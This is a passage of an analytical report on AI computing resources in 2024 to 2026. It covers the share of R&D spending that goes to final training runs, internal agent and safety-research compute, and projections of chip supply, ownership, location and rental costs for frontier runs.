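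These numbers are uncertain, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and include forecasts for the last months of the year. But the errors would have to be very large for final runs to be the main expense. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. The guess about research accounting also makes little difference. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research computing, final runs would rise from about 10 percent of the R&D total to about 12 percent.

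OpenAI hasn't published what the other $4.5 billion paid for. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, generating training data, and training models that are never released. Developers also make trial runs before a large run to find problems while they are still cheap to fix. Even small pieces of work add up. In a hypothetical case, a hundred experiments that each use 5 percent as much computing as the final run would together use five times as much as that run.

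OpenAI isn't unusual in this. Denain and Wu repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their R&D computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D computing | Part spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
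| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, final runs would fall to 12.2 percent of the R&D total, though this is too low because that total still includes the experiments behind those models.

The percentages are shares of spending, and final runs probably make up a larger share of total FLOP. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for errors. If final runs take 10 percent of the chip-time at 40 percent utilisation, and other research takes the remaining 90 percent at 20 percent utilisation, final runs do 18 percent of the arithmetic.

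### Models that work on the next model

Some of the computing that developers count as research is inference, including much of reinforcement learning. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. Employees run models as coding assistants and research agents, and test new models before release. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for auditing how developers use their chips, counts most of this as "internal inference". It also has a category for idle chips, such as spares and new racks that have not started work. An estimate of a developer's fleet can include these idle chips.

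Research agents may already use a noticeable part of a developer's computing. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic has not said how many chips they needed, but an earlier project gives some idea of the cost. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine Claude agents that worked on a safety research problem for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

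The agents in that project cost $22.50 an hour each. At that rate, 30,000 agents would use about $1.5 billion of computing in three months. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the agents would account for about 15 percent of that spending. The true share could be very different, because routine coding may need less computing than open-ended research, and the $18,000 may reflect the prices Anthropic charges customers rather than its own costs.

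In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that the public should be able to see how developers allocate their computing. Anthropic found that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing for AI R&D during a sample week, July 13 to 20, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging*. Safety's share of the computing for AI-driven research was 12 percent.

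Safety work includes alignment research, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside). Anthropic called its figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. Infobae noted that safety research also tends to need less computing than training a large model, so 6 percent of the computing could support more than 6 percent of the research. The 6 percent is a share of R&D computing and leaves out the chips that serve customers. If R&D used about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing that week, safety research used about 4 percent of the total.

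### Serving users

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for R&D and half for inference for around a billion users. Each half cost about $8 billion and was using nearly 900,000 H100e by the end of the year. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, they would have used about 90,000 H100e at that point, which is within the range for a single frontier run.

Anthropic uses most of its computing for R&D, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The article estimated the split from figures in the company's filing for its planned stock-market listing.

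| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, with inference rising from about a quarter of its computing costs in 2024 to half in 2025. Anthropic kept most of its chips on research even though its revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods in the table and it told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available computing.

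A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use only a small share of Anthropic's budget. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent utilisation, it costs about $140 million, or 2.4 percent of the $5.93 billion that the company spent on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Most of the Claude models it released that year needed smaller runs. Ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost less than a quarter of the $5.93 billion.

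### The rest of the world's chips

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. If new chips took three months to install, about 16 million H100e were working worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers had 38 percent of that total, and OpenAI alone had 11 percent.

If installation took six months, only about 12 million H100e were working, which raises OpenAI's share to 15 percent. The combined share is harder to recalculate, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five labs together probably used less than half. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose estimates depend less on this delay, used a combined 20 to 30 percent.

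Nobody has published a full account of how developers use the rest of the hardware, but much of it runs recommender systems. These models choose which posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, and Meta's are large neural networks that train on thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI's central estimates are that Meta used about 0.8 million working H100e for recommenders and other parts of its core business, and that Google used about 0.7 million for internal work outside DeepMind, in products such as search, maps and translation. Together, that is almost a tenth of the world's working chips, and nearly as much as OpenAI had.

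By the same estimates, Cloud customers were using another large part of Google's computing, about 1.1 million H100e, for something other than Gemini. Some of those chips are in Anthropic's total because Anthropic rents them. The rest go to customers who rent chips or run other developers' models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's computing could be up to 5 percentage points higher if it included all the computing that cloud companies use to run the two developers' models for their own customers.

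Smaller developers also train models, and many companies run open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's, whose parameters anyone can download. The computing used to serve an open-weight model can therefore be spread across many companies' chips and left out of its developer's total. Models for images, video, biology and robotics also use AI chips.

### What a run costs to repeat

Repeating a training recipe that already works takes only as much hardware as the final run, which for GPT-4.5 was perhaps 60,000 H100s for four months. Finding the recipe took OpenAI far more, since it spent about ten times as much on R&D computing in 2024 as on all its final runs. The whole fleet is the right measure of what a company needs to find new recipes and sell the results to a billion people.

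A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip some of the experiments needed to find what works. It can read their papers, hear rumours, or train on the output of their models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges, which is consistent with MiniMax spending a larger share of its budget on final runs than OpenAI did. But Z.ai was also behind the leaders, and it divided its spending much as OpenAI did. Even MiniMax spent more than three times as much on other R&D computing as on its final runs, so a developer that is catching up still needs much more hardware than its final run uses.

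## Will training take a larger share of the supply?

The largest developers use a growing share of the world's AI computing, and two of them could hold most of it before 2030. But the share a single training run uses may be falling. That share rises only if the largest runs grow faster than the chip supply, and no developer has published recent figures showing that they do.

### How fast a share can grow

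Suppose training compute grows by a factor $d$ each year and the supply of computing by a factor $g$. If runs keep the same length and utilisation, today's share $s_0$ becomes, after $t$ years,

$$s_t = s_0 \left(\frac{d}{g}\right)^t$$

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), while the supply of new chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, a frontier run's share of the supply doubles every year. The table starts from 0.8 percent, the share of all chips sold by the end of 2025 that a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use.

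| Yearly growth of training compute | Share multiplies each year by | Passes 10% after | Reaches 100% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 2.9 years | 5.5 years |
| 5-fold | 2 | 3.6 years | 7 years |
| 4-fold | 1.6 | 5.4 years | 10.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1 | never | never |
| 1.5-fold | 0.6 | never | never |

The top three rows cover Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the trend. In the bottom row, the share falls to 0.06 percent after five years.

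The share of chips that one run uses grows more slowly when runs get longer. Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, so fivefold annual growth in compute has required only about 3.6-fold annual growth in the computing power used at one time. If that continued, the share of chips would grow 1.43-fold a year and take seven years to pass 10 percent, although the share of chip-time would still double every year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach their practical limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. After that, the share of chips would grow at the full rate in the table.

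### Has the fivefold trend continued?

Most of the evidence for fivefold growth is from before mid-2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed models released since early 2025. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025, which used only slightly more compute than Grok 3's five months earlier.

If the largest run had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. That would take 1.6 million H100e for 90 days. Epoch AI's figures for the largest data center, Colossus 2, range from 1.11 million to 1.5 million H100e, so the run would not fit there in 90 days. It would fit if it lasted six months, because it would then need only 800,000 H100e. A run of this size was therefore possible in 2026, but no one has reported one.

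The best evidence of slower growth is Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, from 2025, was already 1.5 × 10²⁶. But Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model may come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not keep repeating.

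A second piece of evidence, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is weaker than it sounds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data, an unusually close look for an outside group, and concluded that the company's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate. In posts reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR said it was confident that the speed-up was "not due to an increase in the growth rate of training compute".

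METR's statement rules out training runs growing faster than before, but they may still have grown quickly. If Anthropic's training compute had grown fivefold in each of the past two years, its growth rate would not have increased, and the statement would still be true. It would also be true if growth had slowed.

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, the "loss" of its models after pre-training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that the figure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. Larger runs, better algorithms or better data could explain the recent improvement, and the loss figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

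The best evidence on this question would be the total compute of the largest training run completed in 2026. Chip makers will have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of that year, roughly four times as many as when Grok 4 finished training. The largest run would therefore have to use about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match Grok 4's share of 1.3 percent. If it uses less, the share will have fallen. If it uses 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the old trend will have held and the share will have risen to about 3 percent.

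Current guesses put the training compute of the next xAI and Anthropic models at 1.5 to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the break-even point. That point rises as supply grows, and will reach about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2027 if supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

The developers could answer this question immediately. METR saw Anthropic's training-compute data, according to the newsletter thezvi, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Based on public evidence, slower growth seems more likely than a continuation of the old trend, mainly because a leading developer has advanced the frontier with runs smaller than Grok 4's.

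### Research can grow when runs don't

A developer whose final runs stay small can still need many more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing, because each new idea needs an experiment to test it. He uses a model in which the speed of software progress depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and research computing $K$:

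$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress is 1.46 times as fast when research computing stays the same and twice as fast when it also doubles. Tadepalli estimates that METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, and that accounting for growth in research computing lowers that share to less than half.

The exact split is uncertain because the exponents are assumptions. But the argument fits Anthropic's accounts, in which spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The company's share of the world's chips can therefore grow quickly while the share used by its typical training run shrinks.

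### The share that whole companies use

Epoch AI applied the growth rule to OpenAI and Anthropic together in May 2026. It estimated that they held 15 to 20 percent of working AI chips at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 percent within five.

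Epoch AI called this a naive illustration, but it had reasons to expect fast growth to continue for a while. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI internally forecast data-center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Later evidence also points to fast growth. According to You's November analysis, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

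The supply of new chips has grown more slowly than Epoch AI assumed in May, which brings the limit closer. The next table repeats the calculation with 2.5-fold growth in yearly shipments. It starts from the two companies' estimated 2.9 million H100e and ignores retired chips.

| End of year | The two companies (H100e) | All chips sold (H100e) | Share of all chips sold | Share of that year's shipments |
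|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.9 million | 20 million | 15% | |
| 2026 | 12 million | 50 million | 23% | 29% |
| 2027 | 47 million | 125 million | 38% | 47% |
| 2028 | 188 million | 313 million | 60% | 75% |
| 2029 | 750 million | 781 million | 96% | 120% |

The last row is impossible because the two companies would need more new chips in 2029 than manufacturers would make. Quadrupling would have to stop that year, even though the companies would hold only 60 percent of the stock at the start of it. A company growing this fast would run out of new chips to buy well before it held all the existing ones. It could rent existing chips, as Anthropic did when it took over Colossus 1, but other users would then have to give them up.

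Demand from other large developers would bring the date forward. Google, Meta and xAI also want more chips for frontier models, and so do the companies that serve open-weight models.

Once the leaders use most of the supply, their computing can grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that for their computing to keep quadrupling every year, world spending on chips and data centers would have to more than double annually. The average dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold. Spending that started at $1 trillion a year would reach $19 trillion after three years, roughly a sixth of the world economy at its present size. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up the economy dramatically.

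AI development would continue even if growth slowed. If spending on chips stayed level, the stock would still grow for years and the chips would keep improving. Epoch AI expects the leaders to slow down, dominate the industry, or both.

### What the AI 2027 forecast got right

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In its supplement on computing, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027 and that the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold a year. The leader's computing would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year.

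| | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2025 | 11 million H100e | about 13 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| Made in 2026 | 25 million H100e | about 30 million |
| Total at the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 50 million |
| Leader's share around the end of 2025 | 9% | 9% (OpenAI, of all chips sold) |
| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) |

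The supply forecast was slightly low, and the forecast of the leader's share was almost exact. The supply forecast was close partly by luck. Dean thought the world had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 6.8 million, so the stock started lower than Dean thought and then grew faster than forecast.

Dean forecast a training run about eight times as large as the largest one known. Dean assumed that the leading company would put 40 percent of its computing into training runs, but the final runs for OpenAI's released models took about 7 percent of its computing spending in 2024. Dean's category is broader than final runs, which explains some of the difference. Still, replacing 40 percent with 7 percent reduces the forecast from 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 7 × 10²⁶, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The main mistake was therefore in how a company would divide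 its chips, whereas the 2022 forecast was wrong because it extended a growth rate that was already slowing.

Even in this scenario of very rapid progress, a single training run uses only a small share of the world's computing. Multiplying the leading company's share of that computing by the part it spends on training gives 3.6 percent for the run that ends in February 2026, about 5 percent for the next one, and 3.6 percent by late 2027. The share falls in 2027 because Dean expected automated researchers to need more chips for experiments and for generating training data. By the end of that year, the leading company uses 57 percent of its computing for these two purposes and 20 percent for training runs.

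### What limits the supply of chips

The growth of supply depends on how many chips factories can make and how much computing each chip can do. Dean estimated that production, measured by silicon area, would grow 1.65-fold a year and performance per unit area 1.35-fold, which together give about 2.2-fold annual growth in computing power.

TSMC prints the circuits for AI accelerators on silicon discs called wafers. Dean calculated that accelerators used at most 3 percent of the wafer capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. Phones and ordinary computers used most of the rest, so AI companies could expand for several years by taking capacity from other products. Dean expected this room for expansion to run out after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow to about 1.25-fold a year. If performance per area kept improving at the same rate, the supply of computing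 would then grow only 1.7-fold a year.

**Advanced packaging.** An accelerator needs thousands of very short connections between its processor and memory, and TSMC makes these in a separate step. AI chips already used most of TSMC's capacity for this step in 2025, so they could take little more from other products. TSMC reportedly expanded that capacity 2.5-fold in 2024 and then planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026.

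**High-bandwidth memory** is ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stacked in layers so that the processor can read it much faster. SK Hynix makes about 60 percent of it, and Samsung and Micron make most of the rest. Taller stacks are harder to make, so Dean expected memory output to grow about as fast as packaging, and expected memory and packaging to be the tightest limits through 2027.

Finished chips also need buildings and electricity. Blackwell systems provide about 1,210 H100e per megawatt, and at that rate the 30 million H100e shipped in 2026 would draw roughly 25 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so owners have to start construction long before they know how much customers will pay for the computing.

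Epoch AI argued in an earlier essay that such delays would be enough on their own to slow the growth of computing. A company can rent a few hundred GPUs almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years. Its best guess was that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the wait. Investors want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so longer waits would delay each expansion. On that reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2035, instead of around 2030 as a simple extrapolation suggested.

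The slowdown has not yet appeared in the leading companies' spending. The essay put the growth of OpenAI's computing at about 2.2-fold a year, and OpenAI's spending has since grown threefold a year. The essay also noted that builders can sometimes move much faster, as xAI did when it finished Colossus 1 in 122 days. But many of the chips and buildings that arrived in 2026 were ordered earlier, so the longest delays have not had time to show.

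Money is also a growing constraint. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Dean had not expected it to reach that level until 2027. According to Epoch AI, the capital spending of the five largest hyperscalers was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which further growth would depend on savings or borrowing. Anthropic's computing costs rose to 58 percent of its revenue in the same quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). They had been about 48 percent in the previous quarter, judging by the revenue per dollar of computing in its stock-market filing.

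In late 2026, however, chip supply seems to be a tighter limit than money. Rental prices for GPUs had risen about 30 percent by May, and in November an overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described chip demand as exceeding supply. Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

The tightest stage of chip production is less clear, but memory is a strong candidate. Alderson, a blogger, points to one type of ordinary DRAM whose price rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and high-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM chips. He also thinks shortages of power and construction workers are delaying data centers, and he expects relief only when new factories open in 2028. Packaging capacity may be just as scarce, but it has no public price that would show the shortage.

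These shortages won't necessarily limit an individual training run. METR saw no convincing evidence that training compute would become a significant bottleneck for Anthropic within 12 months, though it changed its view several times during the assessment and may have missed something. A developer can also increase its training compute without new chips by moving chips it already has from other work to training. According to Epoch AI's essay, this alone could sustain fivefold growth for another one to two years.

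### Customers compete for the same chips

Moving chips into training means taking them from research or from customers. In 2026 customers already wanted more computing than AI companies could supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while the number of software developers using its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

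Serving customers is also very profitable, so a training run costs more in lost revenue than in chip rental. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue from at most $2.4 billion of computing for paying customers, or about $6.80 per dollar. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about $140 million of computing, which could have brought in nearly $1 billion from customers at that average rate. The actual loss is probably smaller, because the next customer is likely to pay less than the average one and some chips are better suited to training.

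Anthropic kept most of its chips on research, so it evidently expects better models to earn more later than extra customers would now. OpenAI has moved towards serving customers, which suggests that competition for chips does not lead every developer to make the same choice.

In the longer run, training and serving customers support each other, because customers' payments help fund the next purchase of chips. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the chips, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. If revenue falls short, the company will have to raise more money or buy fewer chips, and its share of supply will grow more slowly.

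### Several sites for one run

A training run may outgrow the largest data center long before it uses up the world's supply of accelerators. The largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, while training compute on the old trend grows fivefold a year. Longer runs have made up most of the difference, but that can't continue once runs reach nine months.

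Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to hold 3.7 million H100e by January 2028. If training compute kept to the fivefold annual trend from Grok 4 until then, a frontier run would use about 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That would take 9 million H100e for 90 days, more than twice Hyperion's expected capacity, or 3 million for nine months. Any further growth would require a larger site or several sites at once.

Training across several sites is difficult because the copies of the model must be kept synchronized. Suppose two sites each train a copy of a model with a trillion parameters, and after every training step each site sends the other a 16-bit number for every parameter. That is 2 terabytes in each direction, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the exchange adds 8 percent to the time, unless the chips can keep calculating while the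 data travel. With a link a tenth as fast, it would add 80 percent. Developers can reduce the traffic by sending less precise numbers or exchanging them less often, but the model may then learn less from each step.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Many sites can generate attempts at tasks independently and send back text and scores, which take up far less space than a trillion parameters. The sites still need a fresh copy of the model from time to time. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of training, more of a run could use chips outside the main site.

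xAI's trouble in linking Colossus 1 to other sites shows that even fairly short distances can be a problem. If poor links lower utilisation, a developer needs more chips for the same training compute, so training across sites could raise a run's share of the supply even if the model itself were no larger.

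## Who can obtain enough accelerators to train a frontier model?

Five US companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, but other developers can rent chips. Renting 32,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, costs about $180 million, which many large companies and most rich governments could pay. Finding that many connected chips during a shortage is harder, and the research behind a frontier model usually costs several times as much as the run.

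### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in its own TPUs, while the other four relied mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any of the leading US hyperscalers.

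The table converts these shares into H100e, using the total of 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

| Owner | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | 5 million |
| Meta | about 11% | 2.3 million |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | about 35% | 7 million |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% | 1 million |
| Everyone else | about 24% | 5 million |

The last row includes xAI and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the table, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that provides it. It also treats ownership informally, counting chips as the technology company's even when outside investors own part of the data center, as with Meta's future Hyperion site.

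A company can own chips without being a frontier developer. Microsoft and Amazon train their own large models, but Epoch AI considers the laboratories at Google and Meta much more advanced. Oracle mainly rents its chips to others.

### Where the chips are

In October 2026, Epoch AI released a second estimate, which uses customs records and domestic production data to work out which country the chips went to. It estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

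The hyperscalers' 71 percent share and the United States' 72 percent share are close only by coincidence. Hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, and the chips in them count toward the hyperscalers' share but not the United States' share, which is based on location. The United States' share also includes chips owned by other companies, such as xAI.

For China, the location estimate is about twice the ownership estimate. Smuggled chips probably explain most of the difference, because the ownership data leave them out. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median to the 1 million H100e that Chinese companies officially owned raises their share from about 5 percent to more than 8 percent.

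Customs records can reveal some of the chips smuggled to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* points out that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The customs estimate also covers part of 2026, but this explains the gap less well because China's share of ownership had been falling.

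In both estimates, China's total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes them. Its two methods, one based on chip supply and the other on what China's models need, both gave about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, or roughly a tenth of all chips sold by then.

| Estimate | What it counts as Chinese | China's part |
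|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | Huawei's chips and official purchases by Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, by location, since 2022 | Chips that ended up in China | about 10% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, March 2025 | Large AI systems in China | 15% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100e |

The 15 percent figure is the least reliable of the shares because it comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

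### Contracts and investments

Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the chips it used. The others rent chips from cloud companies, often under multi-year contracts. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Amazon and Google. Epoch AI reports that in April 2026, Anthropic agreed on expansions of several gigawatts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier.

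Anthropic plans to spend at least $518 billion over ten years on AI infrastructure from SpaceX, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other suppliers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites documents seen by Reuters. Cloud companies can use contracts of this size to justify building new data centers, but much of the new capacity is then reserved before it opens.

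Some cloud companies also invest in the developers that rent from them. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Anthropic made Amazon its main provider of computing for training. In such deals, the developer pays part of the investment back to the cloud company as rent and gets chips long before its own revenue could pay for them. A newcomer without such a backer has to raise the money elsewhere.

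### Renting from a rival

Developers also rent from each other. In May 2026, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

xAI had the chips to spare because of its trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites, as Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports. A customer with a different use for the chips could avoid the problem. Anthropic said that Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, would improve service for its paying subscribers, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Serving users doesn't require all the chips to work in step, and the lease could free other hardware for training.

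The contract runs for three years but originally guaranteed only six months, because either side could leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short commitment so that it could take the chips back if it needed them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. Six months is long enough for a training run, but it is risky to rely on such a short guarantee for a service that customers expect to use for years.

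Anthropic and SpaceX have since expanded the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing in October put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. Neither company can give notice on one agreement before January 2027 or on the other before March 2027. The total could reach $84.5 billion, according to 凤凰网.

SpaceX's accounts suggest that the larger payments had already begun. Anthropic provided roughly $5 billion, or about 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's $14.58 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Three months at the original rate would have cost $3.75 billion.

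### The rental price of one run

A 90-day run on 32,000 H100s uses about 69 million GPU-hours. The usual 2025 price was $2 per GPU-hour, and adding the 30 percent rise that Epoch AI found by May 2026 brings it to about $2.60.

The Colossus lease gives a second figure. The original agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. But many of these chips are faster than an H100. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100e, and the other 105,000 GPUs would add about 265,000 H100e if they were all Blackwells. On that assumption, Anthropic paid about $3 per H100e-hour.

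| Price per H100-hour | Basis | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | Usual price in 2025 | $140 million | $690 million |
| $2.60 | The same, plus 30 percent | $180 million | $900 million |
| $3.00 | Colossus lease | $210 million | $1.04 billion |

A new customer that needs 32,000 connected chips at short notice may pay more than these prices, and a developer with a long contract or cheaper chips, such as Amazon's Trainium, may pay less. The figures in the last two columns are based on 40 percent utilisation and would all double at 20 percent.

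A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $180 million, which is a small expense for the largest developers. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and the run would cost less than 0.4 percent of that. Anthropic spent almost $19 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, and the run would cost about 1 percent of that. But the run would cost more than MiniMax, a small developer, spends on all its R&D computing in a year.

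Buying the hardware costs more upfront than renting it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the hardware for Colossus 1 cost $7 billion when it had 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip. At that price, 32,000 chips would cost $1.1 billion, about six times the rent for one run. Buying makes sense only for a developer that can keep the chips busy for years, and that developer also needs a building and a power supply. Renting makes more sense for a developer that needs one large run, if it can find a cluster.

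Some smaller developers have found a large cluster. Reflection's cluster for Beam was equal to about 27,000 H100e. At $2.60 per H100e-hour, Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning would cost around $46 million.

### Chinese developers

China's own hardware is behind in computing power per megawatt. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, slightly less than OpenAI's fleet provided at the end of 2023 and about 40 percent of what Blackwell systems provide. A Chinese developer that uses Ascend chips therefore needs about two and a half times as much electricity as one that uses Blackwell for the same peak computing power.

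Horinger has grown quickly, from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, but it will probably fall further behind the largest US sites. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million. Horinger would then have about 4 percent of Hyperion's computing power, compared with 7 percent of Colossus 2's in late 2026.

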